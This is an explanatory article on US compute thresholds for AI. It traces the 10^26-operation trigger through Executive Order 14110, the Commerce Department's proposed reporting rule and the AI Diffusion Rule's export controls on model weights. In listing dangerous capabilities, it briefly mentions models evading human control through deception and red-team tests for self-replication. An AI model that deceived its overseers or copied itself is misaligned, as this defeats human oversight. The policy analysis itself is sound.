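# US federal compute thresholds for AI, from Executive Order 14110 to the Trump administration's reversal

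## The 2023 executive order and its 10^26 reporting trigger

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty or control applies to an AI model. The United States adopted its first on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad directive on AI. One section required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes this as the first real-world compute threshold.

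In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a standing reporting rule based on the same 10^26 threshold, and in January 2025 it used the threshold in export controls on model weights, the learned numbers in a trained model. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 that month. His administration stopped enforcing the export rule in May 2025 but left its control on weights in the regulations until November 2026. By then federal policy had turned to testing what models can do.

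### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that chips perform while a model learns from data. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. The order also counts operations on whole numbers. Training compute is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, whereas operations per second measure the speed of the hardware. KSL's 2024 news story about these thresholds, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, mistakenly gave the trigger as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would take roughly 100 billion of the leading AI chips of the day.

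For a language model, the usual estimate needs only two inputs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then calculates backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation and adds four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only part of the network for each token, the parameter count should include only the active part.

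Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the dimensions of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is 38% of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations with a model of the same size. Developers choose model size and token count before training, so they can tell in advance whether a planned model will reach the threshold.

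The estimate depends on how operations are counted. Chips typically do a multiplication and an addition together, as one "multiply-accumulate" step. The 2023 order did not specify how to count this step. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and industrial surveys, counted it as two operations in its proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Counting it as one would halve the Llama figure.

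A larger ambiguity is which computation counts toward the threshold. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there was no agreed standard, and most estimates covered only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general knowledge. The European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would be under the American threshold if only pre-training counts, but over it if both stages count. This hardly mattered in 2023 because the later stages used little computation by comparison, but it matters more now that developers put far more computation into reinforcement learning.

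### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out the reporting duties. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose them under the Defense Production Act of 1950, and this use of the act drew legal objections.

The first duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping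 non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model capable of such tasks meets the definition even if the released product has safeguards against them.

These companies had to keep the government informed on an ongoing basis about:

- their current and planned training activities, including physical and cyber protections for the training process;
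- who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous abilities and flaws, together with any steps the company had taken in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, a company had to report test results only if it had run tests on any of four subjects: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

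The second duty required any individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Section 4.2 did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model, and it was unclear what would follow from an alarming report. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told CNBC that the companies would have to describe their precautions "and to allow us to judge whether that's enough". But in Henshall (2023), *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, said it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a model failed its tests. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Henshall that he expected the government to block such a model's deployment or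 even order its deletion.

### The interim numbers

Section 4.2(b) left it to the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, these conditions applied:

- for any model, more than 10^26 operations in training;
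- for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, more than 10^23 operations;
- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, with the machines in a single data centre and linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second.

The networking condition separates a cluster that can work on one training run from a building full of unrelated servers.

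At its theoretical maximum, a cluster that just meets the reporting condition would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training runs lose time to moving data between chips and to faults. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable figure for a large run, the same job would take 29 days. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to meet the condition.

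| H100-class chips | Peak operations per second | Days to 10^26 at peak | Days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 11.6 | 29 |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10^19 | 23 | 58 |
| 25,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 46 | 116 |

As the lower rows show, a company could train a reportable model on a cluster far too small to report. With 25,000 chips, training would take about four months, which is practical. The cluster reporting requirement therefore covered only sites that could complete a 10^26 run quickly. Its threshold was also ambiguous, because the order did not specify the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips would be enough to reach the threshold if measured at 8-bit precision.

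The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would pass it in about three days, so many organisations that could never attempt a frontier language model could reach it.

### Why the order defined danger by capability and triggered reports by compute

The definition of a dual-use foundation model reflects officials' concern about what a model could do. Such a definition is hard to apply before training, because a company does not yet know which dangerous abilities will emerge. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a military-affairs think tank, told Henshall that experts did not yet know how to define which models were dangerous enough to qualify. Section 4.2(a) avoided this difficulty by requiring companies to report on *potential* dual-use foundation models. The order used compute to identify those models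 until Commerce could devise a better test.

Compute has practical advantages as a reporting trigger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that developers can estimate it before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. Because runs at this scale cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms. Compute is also statistically linked to capability. Under the "scaling laws" that researchers have measured, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, though useful and dangerous skills follow less predictably. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models, for instance, could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Compute, which Scharre called a "crude proxy", can therefore help identify models that deserve a closer look, but it can't show what a given model is able to do.

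The link between training compute and capability also weakens over time. The same article cites research estimating that improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 6 × 10^24, well below the reporting threshold. This is a strong reason for the instruction to update the thresholds regularly.

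The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model didn't fully match its reporting trigger from the start. A model trained mainly on protein sequences is hardly "trained on broad data", and it may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Read literally, the definition would exclude many of the models that the 10^23 threshold seems meant to cover.

### Where the number came from

Section 4.2(b) gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The most direct explanation comes second-hand from Scharre, who attended a White House briefing on the order. He told Henshall that an administration official had said there that the threshold was meant to exclude current models but cover the next generation of the most advanced ones.

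The arithmetic fits. The research organisation Epoch estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, then the most capable public model, with about a fifth of the threshold, or 2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch also found that training compute had been doubling every six months. At that rate a fivefold increase takes about 14 months, roughly one model generation. Money gives another sense of the scale. Comparing the American number with the EU's 10^25, Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, wrote that very few US companies had likely spent $100 million on a single training run, while many companies had spent more than $10 million. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.)

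The 10^26 figure had come up in Congress six weeks before the order. On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND Corporation scientist who had worked on technology policy at the White House, told a Senate subcommittee that special requirements could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". His testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), is a clear precedent with the same reasoning about staying just ahead of existing models, but it does not prove where the White House got the number. Alstott proposed requiring companies to secure their models against theft, while the order asked them only to describe their security. He also wanted the government to hear about clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, about a tenth of the number implied by the order's cluster condition.

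In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent RAND a hostile letter asking it to explain its role in drafting the order and accusing the administration of using AI policy to censor speech. Cruz wrote that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). This is an overstatement, because Alstott wanted independent assessors to examine frontier models, with the possibility of holding back any that proved unsafe, and section 4.2 contains no such provision.

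None of these accounts ties 10^26 to a particular dangerous ability. If Scharre's report is right, officials set the threshold slightly above the compute used to train the largest models of 2023. People involved in such rules told KSL that the thresholds were an imperfect starting point. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought the metric was already becoming obsolete, but said it had emerged in "good faith".

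### The cloud-provider proposal and the January 2024 survey

Companies abroad can train models on American hardware by renting it from cloud providers. Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to propose regulations, also within 90 days, requiring US providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, and US providers would have to cut off any reseller that refused.

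The interim test was narrower for foreign cloud customers. Section 4.2(b) treated models and clusters separately, but a foreign customer's run counted only if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of the 10^20 class. A customer who rented 25,000 chips for four months would not have met the test. The legal basis also differed. In the letter to Congress printed with the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden based the cloud provisions on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency.

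Commerce published its proposal at the end of January 2024, together with proposed rules for verifying the identity of foreign cloud customers. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order a year later, so the duty to report foreign training runs never took effect.

The duty on AI developers went further, extending to companies that were only planning to develop a model. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Covering plans mattered because the interim condition applies to any model that "was trained" above the threshold, and by Epoch's estimates no such model existed when Biden signed the order.

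BIS treats survey answers as business confidential, but in its September 2024 Federal Register notice it put the number of companies above the model and cluster thresholds at "between zero and 15". That is a loose figure from an agency that had been collecting mandatory answers for months, though confidentiality may explain it. BIS also wrote in the notice that the 10^26 threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

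## The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports to the Commerce Department

The January 2024 survey gave BIS a snapshot of the industry, but Biden had ordered ongoing reporting. On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent regulation in the Federal Register and gave the public a month to comment. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. Read literally, the proposal left out subsidiaries incorporated abroad, even those wholly owned by American companies.

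### One training run, from notice to silence

BIS proposed dividing reporting into a short email notice and a questionnaire. Notices would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each would cover the following six months.

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and a developer planned a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 H100 chips, starting on 1 June. At 40% utilisation the run would take 116 days and end in late September. The developer would notify BIS of the run by email on 15 April, because the April notice would have to include everything planned up to 15 October. A run planned for November could wait until the July notice.

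BIS would then send its questions. If they arrived on 1 May, the developer would have 30 calendar days to answer, until 31 May, the day before training begins. The questions would have to cover the subjects listed in the order, but BIS could add others. The developer would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days, which could be extended, to respond to a request for clarification. None of this would delay training, because BIS did not propose a power to approve or refuse it, and the developer could start on 1 June whatever its answers contained.

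On 15 July, with training under way, the developer gives notice again. It is less clear whether it must report the run a third time in October. BIS wrote in the preamble that reports would cover the quarter just ended as well as the next six months, which would require a third notice for the run. But the proposed regulation's instructions for notices mention only planned activities. On that reading, a developer with nothing new planned would send its first "affirmation of no applicable activities" on 15 October. It would send seven of these in a row, the last on 15 April 2027, and could then stop. Any new run or cluster above the thresholds would restart the count, so a leading developer would probably never reach seven.

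Under the narrower reading, BIS could also miss the red-team results for the finished model, which are arguably the most useful thing it could learn. BIS sends questions only after a notice of applicable activities. Our developer answers its last set in the summer, before the model is finished, and sends only affirmations from October. A company planning another large run would get new questions, so the problem mainly affects developers that train one large model and plan no others.

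BIS estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies reported, the top of its "zero to 15" range, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The total was low because the threshold was so high that few if any models had yet passed it.

### How BIS changed the order's triggers

BIS kept the order's two headline numbers but altered the conditions around them.

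| Condition | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a model report | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Separate survey at the same threshold |
| Multiply-accumulate step | Not specified | Two operations |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
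| Cluster location | A single data centre | No condition |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |

The words "any AI model" make the trigger broader than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A company training a very large weather model would have to notify BIS, even if the model could only forecast weather. Elsewhere in the notice, BIS described the trigger as a dual-use foundation model training run, so the breadth may have been a drafting error.

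BIS also defined training to include both pre-training and fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. This partly settles which computation counts, but not whether a developer must add the stages together. If the stages pass 10^26 only when combined, a developer could argue that they are separate runs. Generating synthetic data seems to fall outside the definition, since the model producing the data is not learning from it.

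The higher networking speed would have excluded some older clusters. Nvidia's reference systems for the H100 used 400 Gbit/s links, while those for its predecessor, the A100, used 200. Removing the single-site condition would have brought in other clusters. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and under the order's wording a company could split a large cluster between two buildings and report neither half. BIS would have counted machines "transitively connected" by fast links, so if A connects to B and B to C, all three belong to one cluster. But it still specified "data center networking", which leaves it unclear whether a fibre line between two campuses would count.

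Nvidia advertises about twice the normal speed for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. BIS excluded that higher figure by specifying "without sparsity". It didn't specify the precision of the arithmetic, though, so it was still unclear whether to use 16-bit or 8-bit speeds.

### Whether a defence-supply law reaches AI safety reports

BIS based the rule on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require reports and records "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act, including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS.

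The argument for using it on AI begins with military supply. Makers of aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, and BIS expected foundation models to make those products much better. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could supply such models and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also had to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use, where an accident could kill someone. BIS also argued that the government must prepare the defence industry for adversaries who use these models to develop weapons, and so needed test results on subjects such as biological weapons and self-replication.

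Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, called for BIS to withdraw the proposal. It described the rule as an abuse of powers dating from the Korean War that could stifle innovation and expose proprietary information. The legal concern is understandable, because Congress passed the act so that the government could secure supplies for defence, and BIS was using it to monitor commercial products for hazards, a job that Congress had not assigned to any agency. BIS's account of its usual surveys also supports the objection. Most ask about matters such as employment, supply chains, finances and production, sometimes with a few non-standard questions, which is very different from imposing an open-ended duty to report whether a chatbot can copy itself.

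BIS has a decent reply, since the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and section 705 is a power to ask questions. BIS was not ordering anyone to build a model, sell one to the Pentagon or keep one off the market. The act also allows the government to publish the answers only if the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably has the better case on the wording of section 705. The objection is stronger as an argument about the limits of the government's power. If a possible threat to homeland security is enough, the government could demand regular safety reports on almost any powerful technology. BIS was open about the wider aim in its announcement, which referred to models with "limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors". No court had to decide whether the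 rule was lawful, because BIS never finalised it.

### What the commenters wanted

Business groups focused on how often companies would have to report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Raimondo that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told BIS that it supported the goal of safe and reliable models but wanted reports once or twice a year (CCIA, 2024). An annual schedule would save little work if the questionnaire stayed the same length, and the government would lose much of its advance warning. If companies filed one notice each April covering the next six months, one could plan a four-month run in September, start it in November and finish before BIS heard of it.

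In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) warned on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, that the same duties could put open-source developers at a disadvantage, and asked BIS to adjust the reports for their models. Some of the questions do fit such models badly, because a company that has published a model's weights cannot tell the government who has them.

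Groups worried about AI risk supported the rule. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the reporting process as well designed in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) for fuller quarterly reports on red-team tests and safety practices, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, and a registry to track large collections of chips. The confidential channel would have addressed a weakness, because the proposal relied on the companies' own accounts of their models.

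### Is 10^26 a measure of risk?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best-known defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute was the most suitable metric available for an initial filter, but an imperfect proxy for risk that should not be used alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. In their view, a threshold should trigger a notification and closer study, and the results should determine what follows. BIS's proposal closely matches this approach, since its threshold of 10^26 operations would trigger an email from the developer, followed by questions about the particular model.

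Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. A fixed threshold works only if the relationship between computation and performance stays the same, she argued, and that relationship has changed repeatedly in the history of computing. Small recent models were outscoring much larger ones from a year or two before, and developers could improve a finished model with techniques that add little or nothing to its training compute. Hooker preferred thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other indicators of risk.

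The two sides disagree more about which errors matter than about compute. A rich company spends a few hundred hours on paperwork if its harmless model crosses the threshold, but the government gets no report on a dangerous model that stays below it. Hooker's strongest point about a reporting rule therefore concerns the models that a threshold misses, and developments in 2025 strengthened that point.

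In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering and matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built it by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

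That is about 3% of the threshold, and the reinforcement learning added comparatively little. BIS could not have required a report from DeepSeek in China, but an American company that trained a model the same way would not have had to report either.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a stronger one, widens the gap. DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. A model of the same size scored 47.0% when they applied reinforcement learning to it directly. The distilled model benefited from the computation used to build R1, but under BIS's wording only the distilled model's own training would count towards its total.

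A developer can also spend more computation when people use the model, for instance by letting it reason longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid shift toward this approach would undermine governance based on training thresholds, because the same weights can be much more capable for a user with access to more computation. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos described how legal loopholes could let developers stay under a threshold by fine-tuning or reusing existing models, or by relying on extra computation when the model is used.

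Reinforcement learning counts as training under BIS's definition, so a company that uses a lot of computation for it moves closer to the reporting threshold, at least if it must add up the computation from every training stage. New capabilities have also often appeared in expensive models before cheaper ones, so a threshold can give the government early warning that a capability may be coming, even though it can't track how the capability spreads. That warning is unreliable, however. Epoch estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model.

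The number of models above 10^26 operations is uncertain because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. In mid-2025, Epoch estimated that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, the latter at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028. The paper also tests a moving threshold of the kind that Hooker favoured. If it captured every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast was a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A fixed threshold would eventually cover companies well behind the leaders, while a moving one would stay at the frontier and stop covering models at older levels of capability.

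### Never finalised, and apparently never withdrawn

BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, removing the instruction behind the proposal. The spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the proposal at the final-rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (September 2025). The listing is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish the rule, since agencies often carry old entries from one agenda to the next.

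Later documents suggest that BIS let the proposal lapse. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* does not list the rule among the Commerce Department's completed actions for fiscal 2025, and the department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* does not include it among the priorities for fiscal 2026. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of the department's agenda by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists several withdrawn BIS proposals, including one on brain-computer interfaces, but not this one. The firm covers only rules that affect international trade, so it might have left out a domestic reporting rule even if BIS had withdrawn it.

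BIS never finalised the proposal and does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. Proposed rules are not binding, so no company had to send the quarterly emails. However, Section 705 remained in the Defense Production Act, and BIS had already used the section's survey powers in January 2024 without a new regulation.

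## Export controls on model weights: the AI Diffusion Rule from 2025 to its removal in 2026

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which covered both advanced chips and model weights. The 2024 proposal would have required developers above the 10^26 threshold to email BIS and answer questions. The new rule required them to get a licence before sending a model's weights abroad, with a presumption of denial for most recipients.

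BIS had stronger legal authority this time. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government require export licences and allows BIS to issue such rules without first asking for comments. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, although exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Because the rule was based on the 2018 act and not on Executive Order 14110, it stayed in effect when Trump revoked the order later in January.

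### What counted towards 10^26

American export law sorts controlled goods and technology into categories, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS created ECCN 4E091 for the "parameters" (weights) of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations.

BIS specified how to count training operations more carefully than it had in 2024. Developers had to add together the operations used in pre-training and all later training, but not those used to collect and curate the data. A technical note used the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each piece of training data.

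BIS also dealt with distillation, which the 2024 proposal had largely missed. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count all the compute used to train it too.

Counting the compute behind the model that generated the training text closed one gap, but it meant the rule covered even very small models. For example, a small model might be trained with 10^23 operations, a fifth of them on text from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model's total comes to slightly more than 2 × 10^26, so it falls under 4E091 even if it fits on a phone. A company distilling a competitor's model would also need to know that model's training compute, which is usually secret.

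### Open weights and the rising threshold

4E091 did not cover published weights. A company that needed a licence to give its model to a Brazilian bank could instead post the weights online without one. BIS accepted this for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and thought the benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks.

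Controlling a closed model makes little sense if anyone can download an equally good one, so BIS let the threshold rise with the best open model. In effect:

licence threshold = the larger of 10^26 and C

Here C is the number of operations needed to match the most advanced open-weight model on a range of common benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods. If C reached 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a licence. To give exporters certainty, BIS specified that C should not fall as algorithms improved. A developer could rely on published guidance or a formal classification from BIS, or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

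The adjustment didn't quite do what BIS intended. The preamble described it as freeing closed models that were "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the binding note compared operations, not power. Pre-training the base model of DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are open, took only about 3 × 10^24 operations, so an open model of this kind could leave C far below 10^26. A closed model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and performed worse than R1 would still need a licence, although anyone could download R1.

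A separate exemption covered companies that fine-tuned an open model and kept the result private. They could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of what appears to be C, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25. That looks like an error, since the binding text has 2.5 × 10^25, exactly a quarter of 10^26.

The exemption mattered only for very large open models, because 4E091 did not apply until total training compute reached 10^26 operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a company could train it with another 6 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold.

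### Who could receive the weights

The licence requirement applied to every destination. BIS made an exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places: the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met specified security standards.

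The recipient's headquarters mattered more than the location of the server, as these examples for a closed model above the threshold show.

| What an American developer does | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Sends weights to a German company in Germany | No licence, if storage is secure |
| Stores weights in its own data centre in Brazil | No licence, if storage is secure |
| Sends weights to a Brazilian company in Brazil | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
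| Sends weights to a Brazilian company's office in Germany | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Lets a Brazilian company use the model online | No new restriction |
| Publishes the weights | No licence |

Even American companies could not use the exception to store weights in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. BIS waived this rule for permanent employees of companies from the United States and the 18 allies, so an American laboratory would not have needed a licence for each foreign engineer.

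The rule also reached weights that had never been in the United States. BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made goods under American export law when American technology helped to make them. It treated a data centre as a factory and the chips inside as major parts of it. A French company that trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Paris could have shared the weights with a German company under the exception, but would have needed an American licence to send them to a Polish one. Fine-tuning the model on other hardware would not have removed the control.

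The chip controls supported the control on weights, since a country that cannot buy enough chips cannot train such a model itself. BIS required licences for advanced chips worldwide and again exempted companies from the 18 allies. It kept the strict existing controls on China and other embargoed countries. For each remaining country, in the second tier, it set a quota of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) through 2027. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 16,000 TPP, so the quota allowed each country roughly 49,000 H100s.

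The chip rules also used the 4E091 threshold. Before buying chips under the allied exception, a company had to certify that it would not rent them to customers from other countries to train a model above that threshold.

### Why BIS wanted to control weights

BIS argued that weights are the part of an advanced model that an adversary most needs. Researchers often publish a model's general design, and a competent team can reconstruct much of the code, but producing the weights takes months on thousands of chips. A thief can also remove the model's safeguards more easily than a customer using it online can, and the government can't get the weights back once someone has copied them.

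This is a good argument for guarding weights, but it supports an export licence less directly, because a licence would not stop a hacker from stealing weights off a server in California. BIS answered that every additional site abroad creates another opportunity for theft, and that the licence let the government require good security at those sites. The rule would have made overseas storage safer but would not have changed domestic storage.

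BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because it considered controls below that level useless, since developers had already stored models below it around the world and foreign companies offered them too. BIS said government experts agreed that models at 10^26 would "significantly reduce the barriers" to dangerous activities, but it published no test results for this prediction. Like the threshold in the 2023 order, 10^26 was just above the compute used to train existing models. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

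The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wanted the most capable models to spread abroad in stages, to give the government time to study the risks of each generation and developers time to build defences before the weights were widely available. For approved data-centre companies outside the allied group, it set chip limits about 12 months behind the clusters it expected frontier training to need. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also presented the three-year schedule of limits as a way to give industry predictability.

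### The objections and the reply

Most of the protest concerned chips. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat, and Microsoft warned that second-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected that the rule treated EU members unequally. Only ten of the 27 were on the allied list, which left out Poland, Austria and Portugal, among others. Switzerland, Israel and India were also in the second tier.

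Defenders of the rule could point to its allowances for second-tier countries. A buyer there could receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up its country's quota. Larger data-centre operators could apply for approved status and receive far more, and a government could double its country's quota by giving security assurances. Anthropic supported the chip controls but wanted BIS to lower the licence-free amount because smugglers could exploit it.

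The rule's defenders had a fairly strong case that its controls on weights imposed little burden. Developers of the most advanced closed models rarely give their weights to customers, and the rule did not restrict online access. American companies could still serve Brazil from a secure data centre in Brazil. The burden fell mainly on companies and governments in second-tier countries that wanted to hold a closed model themselves, perhaps to keep sensitive data on their own machines or to avoid depending on an American provider.

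The objection about Chinese suppliers is harder to answer. If a Polish or Indian company could not get the weights of a leading American model, it could download an open one from DeepSeek. BIS had partly anticipated this by tying the threshold to open models, but it used their training compute, and DeepSeek's models needed very little. American developers would then lose customers, and the control would not keep a comparable model from anyone. The control would still make sense for the models BIS was most worried about, which were closed models clearly ahead of the open ones.

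### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

By mid-May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) had received 67 comments on the rule. On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's update to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS also promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and a replacement rule.

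An agency can't remove a regulation with a press release, so 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The web version of the release described the rescission as "announced", while the PDF, dated a day earlier, described it as "initiated". Commerce later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that it had only begun the process.

GAO was examining whether Commerce should have sent the policy to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule takes effect, and Congress can then overturn it through a fast-track procedure. Commerce argued that its announcement was only a first step and that the department was merely telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

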